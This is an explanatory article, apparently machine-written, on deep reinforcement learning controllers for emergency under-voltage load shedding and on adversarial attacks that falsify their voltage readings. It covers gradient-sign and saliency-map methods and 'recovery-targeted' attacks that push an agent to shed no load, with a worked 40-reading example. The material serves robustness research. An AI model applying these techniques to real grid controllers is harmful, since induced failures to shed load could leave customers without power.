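# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning controllers for emergency load shedding in power grids

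## What does an emergency load-shedding controller do, and how is one learned?

Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some of the electricity demand on a grid to keep the rest of the grid stable. Utilities reserve it for emergencies. After a short circuit or the loss of a major line, cutting off some customers within a second or two can prevent a blackout that would affect many more. Today, relays with fixed settings usually make that cut. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used deep reinforcement learning to train neural networks as load-shedding controllers, called agents. Through trial and error on a simulated grid, an agent learns where, when and how much load to cut.

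Such an agent bases its decisions on measurements, mainly the voltages at selected points on the grid. If someone falsifies those measurements, even slightly, the agent may cut the wrong load, act too late or do nothing. Computer scientists call this kind of deliberate falsification an adversarial attack.

### Why voltage can stay low after a fault

A fault on a transmission grid is typically a short circuit, such as when lightning or a fallen tree connects a line to earth. Voltage around the fault drops steeply until protective switches "clear" the fault by disconnecting the faulted equipment, usually within about a tenth of a second. Engineers then track the voltage at buses, the nodes where lines, generators or loads connect. They express it in per unit (p.u.), the voltage divided by its nominal value, so 1.0 p.u. is normal.

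Voltage normally recovers almost immediately after a fault clears. In a fault-induced delayed voltage recovery (FIDVR), it stays well below normal for several seconds after the fault is gone. Eto (2015), in *U.S. DOE-NERC Workshop on Fault-Induced Delayed Voltage Recovery*, gives the definition used by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids. Under this definition, induction motors stall, voltage initially recovers to less than 90% of its pre-fault level, and it then takes more than two seconds to reach the level expected after the fault.

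These motors mostly drive the compressors of residential air conditioners. Their rotors are light and store very little energy, so a brief dip in voltage is enough to stop them. *Reactive Power and Load Transient* (Undrill, 2015) examines a 5 kW single-phase motor of this type and puts the time scale of stalling at tenths of a second. When voltage dips, the electromagnetic torque reverses and slows the rotor. The motor stalls, does not restart, and draws five times its normal load current while it remains connected.

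That current keeps the voltage low because a stalled motor draws a large amount of reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains magnetic fields and does no net work. Carrying reactive power through lines and transformers lowers the voltage at the far end. James and Kueck (2015), in *Commercial Building Motor Protection Response Report*, describe a vicious circle in which low voltage stalls motors and the stalled motors hold the local voltage down. Neighbouring motors that survived the fault may then stall too. The episode often ends when the motors' own thermal protection disconnects them.

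A delayed voltage recovery can lead to voltage collapse, a fall in voltage that the grid cannot reverse and that cuts off supply to an area. As voltage sinks, generators reach the limit of the reactive power they can supply, protective devices disconnect overloaded equipment, and the rest of the grid has to carry more. Sources differ on how often a delayed recovery goes that far. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on learned controllers, warns of wide-area outages. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, summarizing an initiative to assess this risk, found that delayed recoveries were common on local distribution systems but generally posed no significant threat to the bulk transmission system. The laboratory's finding deserves more weight, since papers that propose a new controller have a reason to cite the worst case. A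 controller that lets voltage stay below the required level has therefore failed at its task but has not necessarily caused a blackout.

Shedding load breaks the cycle by disconnecting the stalled motors that start it. When a switch disconnects a feeder, everything on that feeder loses power, including the stalled motors. The current through the upstream lines and transformers falls, and voltage rises for the customers who remain connected. Motors that had slowed without stalling can then speed up again. Every further motor that stalls adds to the current, so a late cut may have to be larger than an early one.

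### Relays with fixed settings

The usual device for this purpose is the under-voltage load shedding (UVLS) relay. It measures the voltage at one place and disconnects a set amount of load ΔP if the voltage stays below a threshold V for a time τ. A hypothetical relay set to 0.9 p.u. and 0.5 seconds does nothing during a 0.4-second dip below that voltage but disconnects load during a 0.6-second dip. If the voltage is still low afterwards, the relay can disconnect further blocks of load. NERC's 2014 text of a standard for such schemes, *PRC-010-1*, defines a UVLS programme as an automatic arrangement of distributed relays and controls. The definition explicitly excludes centrally controlled shedding, which is how most of the learned controllers would be classified.

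Relays act quickly, and their behaviour is easy to predict from the three settings. Researchers developing replacements for them object that engineers choose those settings in advance, from studies of a few typical situations, and then leave them unchanged. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such rules cannot keep up with fluctuating demand and renewable generation, although they also describe the relays' actions as "conservative and outdated but safe". The relays also do not communicate with one another, so several substations may each cut load when one cut would have been enough. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the rules are generally not optimal and may disconnect essential loads unnecessarily.

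One such replacement, model predictive control (MPC), predates deep reinforcement learning. It simulates the grid a short way into the future, searches for the smallest set of load cuts that would restore voltage, applies those cuts and repeats the calculation. MPC coordinates the substations, but it needs an accurate model of the grid, and the search may take longer than an emergency allows.

Under-frequency load shedding is a separate scheme that responds to a fall in the grid's frequency, which happens when generation across the whole system is too small for the demand. Low voltage is a more local condition. Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to under-frequency load shedding, for example in *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but results for one scheme may not hold for the other.

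### The task as a learning problem

The standard formulation of learned load shedding comes from Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most of whom worked at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. In reinforcement learning an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many simulated emergencies, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule from observations to actions, so that the sum of future rewards grows. That sum, the return, is

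R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The designers never write down when to shed. They specify what the agent can observe, what it can do and what each outcome is worth, and the policy follows from training.

Huang and colleagues also published the software they used for this, an open platform called Reinforcement Learning for Grid Control (RLGC). It includes a grid simulator that calculates how generators, motors and voltages change over time. An interface in the format of OpenAI Gym, a common toolkit for reinforcement learning, allows existing training algorithms to run on the simulator with little change. The RLGC Project's code page includes a training script for load shedding on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard simulated grid with 10 generators, based on New England. Other groups can therefore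 train a comparable agent without access to a utility's data.

For their load-shedding experiment, Huang and colleagues modified that system by placing the loads at buses 4, 7 and 18 behind transformers and modelling half of each load as air-conditioner motors, so that some faults would produce a delayed recovery. The agent controls the load at these three buses.

The controller observes eleven numbers at each step. Eight are voltages, measured at buses 4, 7, 8 and 18 and on the low-voltage side of the transformers. The other three are the fractions of load still connected at the controlled buses. The network receives the ten most recent snapshots together, or 110 numbers, because a single snapshot does not show whether voltage is rising or falling. The controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so ten snapshots cover about one second.

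At each decision, the agent chooses for each of the three controlled buses whether to cut 20% of that bus's original load or nothing, which gives eight possible actions. Repeated cuts can remove up to a bus's entire load.

To judge success the researchers used a recovery standard, a list of minimum voltages that a bus must regain by set times after the fault is cleared. They took it from the 2009 planning criteria of Exelon, an American utility company. Zhang and colleagues state the same standard with its first step made explicit:

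| Time after the fault is cleared | Minimum voltage |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.70 p.u. |
| 0.33 s | 0.80 p.u. |
| 0.5 s | 0.90 p.u. |
| 1.5 s | 0.95 p.u. |

The reward turns this standard into a score. At each step it is

r = c₁·ΣΔV − c₂·ΣΔP − c₃·u

and each of its three parts is a penalty. ΔV is the amount by which a bus falls short of the voltage required at that moment, written as a negative number, and zero if the bus meets the requirement. ΔP is the load cut in that step. The last term, u, counts invalid actions, such as an order to cut load at a bus that has none left. Huang and colleagues set the weights at 260, 150 and 3 after a rough search followed by trial and error. A separate rule replaces the whole formula with a reward of −1,000 if any bus is still below 0.95 p.u. more than four seconds after the fault is cleared.

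If a bus is at 0.85 p.u. one second after the fault is cleared, when the standard requires 0.90, the shortfall of 0.05 loses the agent 13 points at every decision, or 65 points over half a second. From 1.5 seconds onwards the requirement is 0.95, and the same voltage loses 26 points each time. Cutting 40 MW brings a single penalty of 60 points, if one unit of load is the customary 100 MW. Waiting therefore loses few points if the voltage will soon recover by itself but many if it will not, and the agent has to tell these cases apart from the last second of readings. Voltage above the requirement earns nothing, so the best policy restores it just far enough with the smallest possible cut.

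### How training produces a policy

Three training algorithms recur in this literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, limits the size of each update, and uses only experience gathered with the latest version of the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value, reuses stored experience, and adds a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

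Huang and colleagues used DQN. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and eight outputs, one for each possible action, so the decision comes down to which of eight numbers is the largest. The algorithm improves the estimates with a rule that compares two successive moments. The value of an action in the present state should equal the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

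Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

When the two sides differ, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. To keep training stable, the algorithm stores past experience and learns from random samples of it, which prevents the latest few seconds of one simulated emergency from dominating. It also calculates the right-hand side with an older copy of the network that it updates only at intervals. The agent acts at random early in training and does so in 2% of its decisions by the end.

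Each training episode began with the grid operating normally. After one second, the simulator applied a short circuit at bus 4, 15 or 21 for 0.05 or 0.08 seconds. Some episodes had no fault, so that the agent would also learn when not to shed load. Training took 1.2 million decisions and 21 hours on one workstation.

### How the agent compared with relays

The researchers then tested the agent on 960 scenarios, combining 30 fault locations, four fault durations of up to 0.1 seconds, four levels of demand between 80% and 120% of the original, and two sets of motor parameters. In 462 of the scenarios, voltage would have recovered too slowly without shedding. The agent scored a higher total reward than UVLS relays in 92.22% of those 462.

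The researchers also compared the agent with model predictive control (MPC). In the 229 scenarios where MPC had an exact model of the motors, the agent did better in only 57.22%. In the other 233, they raised two motor-stalling parameters by 10% to imitate the errors of a real grid model, and the agent did better in 90.56%. The agent's average computation time was 0.13 seconds, while MPC's was 23.73 seconds, far too long for a standard whose last deadline is 1.5 seconds.

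One scenario shows why the agent and the relays got different results. With demand at 120%, the altered motor parameters and a 0.1-second fault at bus 3, the agent restored the voltage at all three controlled buses to the required level. Three seconds after the fault was cleared, the relays still had not done so, and they kept shedding load. They shed 120 MW at bus 4 (60% of the load), where the agent shed none, and 14.64 MW more than the agent at bus 18. The total rewards were −1,271.61 for the agent, −1,548.14 for MPC and −3,778.80 for the relays. MPC raised the voltage slightly higher than the agent did but shed more load to do it, and the extra voltage did not increase the reward.

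The agent scored higher than the relays in 92.22% of scenarios, and the relays did at least as well in the rest, roughly one in thirteen. The score is the reward that the agent was trained to maximise, whereas nobody had tuned the relays' rule to it. The 92.22% therefore doesn't measure how often the agent met the recovery standard or how often the relays missed it. Some advantage is still plausible, because an agent that receives readings from several buses can cut load at one bus to support its neighbours instead of cutting load at each, and separate relays cannot.

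Huang and colleagues also tested the agent with imperfect readings. In the scenario just described, they added random errors to the observations, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a size of 1%, and the agent's decisions did not change. In a similar test, a second agent, which controls an electrical brake for generators, outperformed an older learning method in every noisy scenario. Based on these results, they called their method robust to noise in the observations. This kind of test covers ordinary instrument error, which is as likely to raise a reading as to lower it.

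### Later versions

Work after 2019 has mostly kept this formulation and changed how the agent learns or how it represents the grid. An early concern was how much computation training required. Zhang and colleagues recorded what conventional UVLS relays do in simulated emergencies and added those records to the agent's stored experience, so that it started with passable examples as well as random attempts. They also replaced raw voltages in the observation with each bus's distance from the recovery standard, and designed a reward that is negative when voltage falls short and otherwise equals the share of load still connected. This reward removed the weights that Huang and colleagues had to tune by hand. Other groups cut the number of simulations by training the agent partly on a learned model of the grid, as in *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement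 Learning*, or built safety requirements into the reward, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020).

Learned controllers also have to handle larger grids and changing conditions. A policy trained under one set of conditions may do badly under others, and retraining takes hours. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a policy that can be adapted to new conditions by finding new values for a small set of internal variables. They tested it on a simulated 300-bus system and reported better results than earlier learned controllers and MPC. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead addresses grid size by arranging the learning in a hierarchy.

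Zhang and Yue (2024), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Deep Reinforcement Learning for Post-Contingency Grid Emergency Voltage Control*, divide the grid into areas and give each one its own agent. During training, the networks that evaluate the agents' actions use information from every area, and a weighting mechanism selects what is relevant to each agent. After training, each agent acts only on the voltages in its own area, which reduces the need for fast communication across the grid. The agents are graph networks whose structure includes the grid's wiring, and they process each bus's voltage together with those of the buses connected to it. The earlier networks received voltages as a long list that did not show which buses were connected.

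*Graph-Based Topological Embedding and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Voltage Control* (2025), from a team at Wuhan University of Technology, combines graph networks with SAC. It again uses the 39-bus system, with three controlled buses. The agent receives twenty past voltage readings for each bus and can cut any fraction of a bus's load, whereas the 2019 agent could only cut fixed blocks of 20%. In training, the simulator switched between four grid layouts, one complete and three with a line missing. The researchers tested the agent on 780 cases with faults at all 39 buses and 20 different layouts. Of these, 476 required load shedding, and in 91.78% of those the agent scored higher than an SAC agent without the graph network. A decision took 0.78 milliseconds.

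That paper gives less evidence for the comparison with relays, which rests on a single scenario, a 0.1-second fault at bus 26 with 1% random noise in the readings. The relays had not restored voltage after four seconds, and they shed more load than the learned controllers did. The graph-based agent scored −1,518.6 in this scenario, plain SAC −1,831.3 and PPO −1,892.6, but one scenario is not enough to rank the algorithms in general. The paper also shows that the test for faulty readings had hardly changed since 2019, with researchers still adding random noise of about 1%.

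### The vocabulary of attacks

An attack differs from random noise because the attacker chooses each error for its effect on the decision. Describing such attacks requires a few terms from machine learning research.

An observation perturbation falsifies the measurements an agent reads without directly changing the physical grid. If s is the true observation and δ is the false change, the agent receives s + δ and chooses its action from that reading, but the action affects the real voltages and loads. For example, the voltage at bus 4 might be 0.88 p.u. while the agent reads 0.90. The motors there still run, or stall, at 0.88, so the false reading can do harm only through the agent's decision.

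The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit researchers set on the size of the false change. A common form allows every reading to move by at most ε in either direction, or |δᵢ| ≤ ε for each reading i. With a budget of 0.01 p.u., a true voltage of 0.93 may appear as anything from 0.92 to 0.94. The limit applies to each reading separately, so an attacker with access to the full observation of the 2019 agent could shift all 110 numbers at once, each by a different amount. Budgets make experiments comparable, and a small one represents a change that an operator or a plausibility check might overlook. Budgets in per unit and in percent are nearly the same near normal voltage, but the difference grows as voltage falls. At 0.7 p.u., 1% is 0.007 p.u.

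Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the structure of the agent's network and its trained weights. The attacker can use these to calculate how a small change in each reading would shift each of the agent's outputs, and then pick the most damaging combination of changes within the budget. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the structure or weights. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes false readings against an agent whose structure and weights are known, such as one trained for the purpose on a similar simulated grid, and uses them on the target agent.

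## Why can small false readings change a shedding decision?

A load-shedding agent combines many voltage readings into one decision, so small errors in the readings can add up. Random errors mostly cancel, but an attacker who knows how each reading affects the decision can choose errors that all shift it in the same direction.

### The attacker's problem

Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, stated the problem for under-voltage load shedding. At every decision, the attacker searches near the true state s for the false state ŝ that gives the agent the lowest reward. In symbols, with π for the agent's policy:

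minimise r(s, π(ŝ)) subject to ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε

The state here is the agent's whole input, meaning the recent voltages and the fractions of load still connected. The double bars denote a distance. Most research measures this distance as the largest change in any single reading, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). This gives the budget of ±ε per reading described earlier.

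Both states appear in the formula because the agent acts on ŝ and the grid responds from s. The attacked agent behaves like an agent with a different policy, as *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, even though the attacker has not altered any of its weights.

Instrument noise and changes in the grid can resemble an attack but pose different problems. Noise follows fixed probabilities that don't depend on how the agent would respond to a reading. Changes in the grid, such as motors that stall more easily than the simulator assumed, leave the readings accurate but alter what happens after the agent acts. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes such changes from false observations, because an agent withstands false observations only if its decisions stay stable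 when its input shifts. The tests of the 2019 load-shedding agent covered noise and altered motor parameters, but not deliberately chosen errors.

### An example with 40 readings

A made-up example with an agent much simpler than a neural network shows the arithmetic. The agent reads 40 voltages and calculates how far each falls short of 0.95 p.u. It multiplies 20 of these shortfalls by +0.20 and the other 20 by −0.15, adds the results, and sheds load if the total exceeds 0.05.

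Suppose every true voltage is 0.85 p.u., a shortfall of 0.10. The first group contributes 20 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.40 and the second −0.30, so the score is 0.10 and the agent sheds load. The table shows what happens when an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.01 p.u.

| False change | Shortfalls, first group | Shortfalls, second group | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Shed |
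| All 40 readings raised by 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Shed |
| First group raised by 0.01, second group lowered by 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 | Do not shed |

Raising every reading lowers the first group's contribution by 0.04 but raises the second group's by 0.03, so the score falls by only 0.01. If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each error according to the sign of that reading's weight, both groups lower the score, by 0.07 in total, although no single reading is further from the truth than before. Errors of a little over 0.007 p.u. would have been enough to change the decision.

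The attack can also make the agent shed load unnecessarily. When every true voltage is 0.94 p.u., each group's shortfall is 0.01, the score is 0.01, and the agent sheds no load. If the attacker lowers the first group's readings by 0.01 and raises the second group's by 0.01, the shortfalls become 0.02 and zero. The score rises to 0.08, and the agent disconnects customers.

Random errors of the same size move the score far less. If each reading is wrong by 0.01 p.u. in a random direction, the score typically moves by about 0.011. The score would have to move by more than four times that to stop the agent from shedding at 0.85 p.u. This agent would therefore almost always pass a 1% noise test of the kind used since 2019, even though it would fail against deliberately chosen errors no larger than the noise.

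The weakness comes from mixing positive and negative weights. If all 40 weights were +0.025, the score at 0.85 p.u. would again be 0.10, but errors of up to 0.01 in every reading could move it by at most 0.01. A real agent can hardly avoid mixed signs, though, because it has to subtract older readings from newer ones to tell whether voltage is rising or falling. Comparing one bus with another also requires subtraction.

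### From weighted sums to neural networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model adds up n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, errors of size ε that match the signs of the weights shift the sum by ε·m·n. The total shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each error stays the same size. They tested a simple linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% when the attack changed each pixel's brightness by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on images with random errors of ±ε hardly helped a neural network in the same study, which still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, compared with 89.4% without such training.

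A neural network does not have one fixed weight for each input. Around any particular state, however, each reading has a slope, which is the rate at which the output changes as that reading rises. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Training software already calculates gradients in order to adjust a network's weights, and an attacker who knows the network can use the same calculation to adjust the readings. Goodfellow and colleagues called the result the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

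ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇J)

J is the loss, which the attacker wants to increase. In the basic version, it measures how far the output has moved from the correct answer. The gradient ∇J gives the slope of J with respect to each reading, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, so every reading moves up or down by the full ε. For the 40-reading agent, the formula gives exactly the matched errors in the table.

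Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack trained reinforcement learning agents in this way, on four Atari video games. The attack was difficult to compute for agents trained with DQN, like the 2019 load-shedding agent, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the same action with the highest estimated value, so the slope of the decision is zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore converted the estimated values into smooth probabilities when they computed the attack, without changing the agent. In many cases, a budget of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more.

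Those agents read four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, while the 2019 load-shedding agent reads 110. Tests on other agents suggest that having fewer inputs offers little protection, although by the ε·m·n argument it should give small errors less chance to add up. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attacked agents that control simulated walking robots. One agent, with only 17 inputs, scored 4,620 without interference, 4,480 with random errors and 914 under the strongest attack with the same budget. Another had 111 inputs, close to the load-shedding agent's 110, and its score fell from 1,487 to 142. These results show that agents with few inputs can be vulnerable, but they don't show how small an error would matter on a grid, because the budgets apply to rescaled readings and do not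 convert to per unit.

Researchers also dispute whether near-linear behaviour explains the weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers were markedly non-linear even over the short distance between an original image and its attacked version, and more so in the direction chosen by FGSM than in random directions. This counts against the 2014 explanation but not against FGSM itself, which uses the slopes only to decide which way to move each reading.

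### Repeated steps and selected readings

FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the true state, and uses it for the whole distance ε. Where the network is strongly non-linear, that gradient may point the wrong way for part of the distance. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an iterative version that takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping every input within ε of its true value.

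Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients, in which older ones count for less. Each step follows this total instead of the latest gradient alone, which keeps the search from getting stuck on small irregularities in the network. They computed false images against one image classifier, Inception v3, and then tried the same images on another, Inception v4:

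| Method | Success on the known network | Success on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| Iterative with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% |

Repetition made the attack on the known network almost certain to succeed, but it also tailored the errors to that network, so fewer of them worked on the other. Adding momentum made more errors work on the other network than before repetition. The second column matters most for a transfer attack.

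All three methods alter nearly every input slightly, whereas a saliency-map attack alters a few inputs by larger amounts. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which the attacker calculates the slope of every output with respect to every input. The attacker uses these slopes to rank the inputs by their effect on the desired output, and this ranking is called a saliency map. The attacker then changes the top-ranked inputs, recalculates and repeats until the output changes. On images of handwritten digits, this produced the chosen wrong answer in 97.1% of attempts and altered an average of 4.02% of the pixels.

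In the 40-reading example, an attacker could raise five readings in the first group by 0.06 p.u. each and leave the other 35 unchanged. The score would drop by 5 × 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.06, to 0.04, and the agent would not shed. The five false readings would be 0.91 p.u. instead of 0.85, a much more visible error at each point. Limiting the size of each error therefore describes a different attacker from limiting the number of false readings, and results under one limit do not carry over to the other.

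Wan and colleagues adapted both families of methods to load shedding. Their saliency-map attack ranks readings by their effect on the decision at one chosen bus, alters two at a time, and stops altering any reading that reaches a physical limit. Their gradient-sign attacks use a function to keep voltages and load fractions within such limits. Image attacks rarely face this requirement because any pixel can take any brightness. Bus voltages constrain one another through the lines that connect them, so false readings can be implausible together even if each looks normal.

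### Pushing towards no shedding

The attacker's choice of loss J determines what kind of mistake the agent makes. An untargeted loss measures how far the agent has moved from its usual action. Huang, Papernot and colleagues used an untargeted loss. They assumed that the agent's top-rated action was the right one and pushed the agent towards any other action.

For load shedding, causing just any wrong action can be a weak goal. The 2019 agent has eight possible actions. Suppose the right one is to cut load at bus 4 alone. An untargeted attack succeeds if the agent picks any of the other seven, including cutting load at buses 4 and 7 together. That error disconnects more customers than necessary, but voltage may still recover.

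A targeted loss measures the distance to one particular action that the attacker wants. Wan and colleagues chose the action of shedding nothing at any bus, and called the resulting attacks recovery-targeted because they aim to stop the voltage from recovering. In their saliency-map version, the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's action and no shedding:

J = ‖π(ŝ) − a₀‖₁

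Here a₀ is the action of shedding no load. The attacker now wants to make J small, so it shifts the readings against the gradient, and the plus sign in the FGSM formula becomes a minus. In principle, the attacker should first work out which action does the most damage in each state. Wan and colleagues instead used a₀ as the target in every state, which is a reasonable substitute when a fault has left voltage too low to recover on its own.

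In a quiet period the agent usually does nothing, so an untargeted attack pushes it towards needless shedding, while a recovery-targeted attack leaves its action unchanged. During an emergency, recovery-targeted attacks did much more damage than untargeted ones to a learned load-shedding agent in Wan and colleagues' simulations.

The survey of attacks and defences *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general argument for targeted attacks. Untargeted methods tend to assume that the attacked agent will perform about as well as the original, which limits the search to mild failures. An attacker can cause failures much further from normal behaviour by first working out a very bad policy and then looking for false readings that make the agent imitate it.

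### How errors build up over an episode

A load-shedding agent's action affects the grid conditions it faces next, whereas an image classifier's error on one picture doesn't affect the next picture. If false readings stop the agent from shedding load, the stalled motors stay connected, others may stall, and 0.1 seconds later the agent faces a grid in worse condition.

This can eventually defeat the attack. If the true voltages in the 40-reading example fall from 0.85 to 0.82 p.u. because the agent did not shed, the true score becomes 0.13. Matched errors of 0.01 remove only 0.07, which leaves 0.06, so the agent sheds load and the attack has only delayed the cut. If voltage had settled at 0.84 instead, the same errors would have kept the agent from shedding.

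Judging an attack therefore requires following it over a whole episode. Zhang, Chen and colleagues provided the standard framework for this, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, its rewards, and the probability p of each next state given the present state and action. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s), which contains every false state that the attacker may present when the true state is s. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of a state is

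V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The agent chooses its action with probabilities π(a|ŝ) based on the false state ŝ, while the next state s′ and the reward R depend on the true state. The attacker picks the ŝ that minimizes the expected total reward. Because that total includes V(s′), the value of the next state, the worst attack may allow a good decision now if it leads to a worse position later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges on the true worst-case values.

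Practical attacks approximate the calculation because nobody can carry it out exactly for a grid with continuous voltages. FGSM does not account for the future. A stronger attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues learns to estimate the long-term return Q(s, a) of each action under the agent's policy, then searches for the false state that triggers the action with the lowest Q in the true state. Earlier attacks of this kind mistakenly evaluated the action in the false state, and correcting this made them more effective.

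The measured damage depends heavily on the choice of approximation. On a simulated hopping robot, an agent trained with PPO scored 3,168 without interference and 2,915 with random errors. With the same agent and budget, an attack that made the agent's action differ as much as possible from its usual one lowered the score to 1,505, and the attack with the learned estimate of Q lowered it to 779. Someone who had tried only the weaker of these two attacks would have thought the agent about twice as robust as it was. Similarly, a load-shedding agent's true worst case may be worse than the strongest attack tried so far.

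### Can a policy be safe in the worst case?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used the SA-MDP to find limits on what even the best possible agent can achieve under attack. In a task with three states, they showed that the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing once an attacker can make one state look like another, while a random policy still earns something. They also proved that some tasks have no policy that is best in every state, because doing better in one state means doing worse in another.

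They did find a limit on the damage. The loss in value is at most a constant α times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that any permitted false reading can cause. For a policy whose probabilities change only slightly, this can be a useful guarantee, and it is the basis for one method of robust training. For a DQN load-shedding agent it guarantees almost nothing. Such an agent either keeps its action or switches completely, so a single state where a false reading can change the decision brings the largest change to its maximum of 1. The constant is

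α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·max|R|

With a typical discount factor of 0.99 and the 2019 penalty of −1,000 for a failed recovery, α is about 20 million, whereas the total rewards in the 2019 example were in the low thousands.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues more optimistically that, in practice, the true state and the false one usually have the same best action. An agent that had learned the task perfectly would then choose correctly from either, and the vulnerability would come from imperfect learning. This is plausible for much of the load-shedding task, since a grid with voltage stuck at 0.85 p.u. needs load shedding just as much as one stuck at 0.86.

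The argument is weakest near the point where voltage can barely recover without shedding. There, a difference of 0.01 p.u. may separate a grid that needs load shedding from one that does not. If the attacker can make both look the same, an agent that sees only the false readings must treat them alike and will be wrong about one. Better training could remove errors like the one in the 40-reading example, where the right decision was clear, but not these. Nobody has measured how much of the load-shedding task falls in this region.

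In their survey, Wu and colleagues trace attacks on observations to weaknesses already found in neural networks trained on labelled examples, such as image classifiers. The many works they review include the SA-MDP, a framework in which an optimal policy may not exist. They also note that an attack may take several steps to show its effect, which makes its strength hard to evaluate. Some researchers now accept that the exact worst case cannot be found and look for a guaranteed minimum performance instead. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) analyses agents that deliberately add random noise to their own observations, and it sets a single budget for all the false changes in an episode. An attacker who uses much of that budget in the first half-second after a fault has less left for later decisions.

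## What happened when load-shedding agents were attacked in simulation?

As of October 2026, only one study is known to have attacked learned under-voltage load shedding directly. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun fed false readings to trained agents on the IEEE 39-bus system and followed the simulated grid through each emergency. Their strongest attack raised the share of time voltage spent below the recovery standard from 0.7% to 39.4%. It is unclear from the published figures how much the readings were altered or how badly each emergency ended.

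### The agents and the attacks

Wan and colleagues used the RLGC platform and kept most of the 2019 task, including the three controlled buses (4, 7 and 18). Their agents received seven numbers per snapshot: the voltages at buses 4, 7, 8 and 18, and the fraction of load still connected at each controlled bus. The 2019 agents received eleven because their input also included voltages on the low-voltage side of the transformers. If the new agents also received ten snapshots at a time, their input was 70 numbers.

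The researchers attacked three agents, each trained with a different common algorithm (DQN, PPO or SAC) from a public software library. The DQN agent could cut either 20% of a bus's load or nothing, as in 2019. The PPO and SAC agents could cut any share up to 50% at each decision.

The attacks took place after training and falsified the agent's readings at every decision. The simulator ended an episode early if the voltage at a monitored bus stayed below the recovery standard for more than four seconds.

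Wan and colleagues ran the white-box experiments on the SAC agent, using five attack methods. Three were gradient-sign methods: one-step FGSM, iterative FGSM, and iterative FGSM with momentum. The other two were the usual saliency-map attack and a variant to which the researchers added momentum themselves. They ran each method in both a conventional and a recovery-targeted version, the latter of which pushes the agent towards shedding no load.

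The paper calls the conventional versions untargeted, which is accurate for the gradient-sign methods because they push the agent away from its usual action. The label is less clear for the saliency-map attacks, because the paper describes that method as targeted by design and does not say which action the conventional versions aimed at. The gradient-sign results therefore give the cleaner comparison between targeted and untargeted attacks.

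### What the metrics measure

Wan and colleagues scored each attack in four ways. One was the average episode reward, which is the total reward per episode averaged over the test episodes. It uses the 2019 formula, so it is always negative, and a lower number is worse.

The bad recovery ratio is the fraction of recorded time during which voltage was below the recovery standard. A value of 0.1 means that voltage was too low for a tenth of that time. The ratio does not measure how far voltage fell below the standard or how much load the agent cut.

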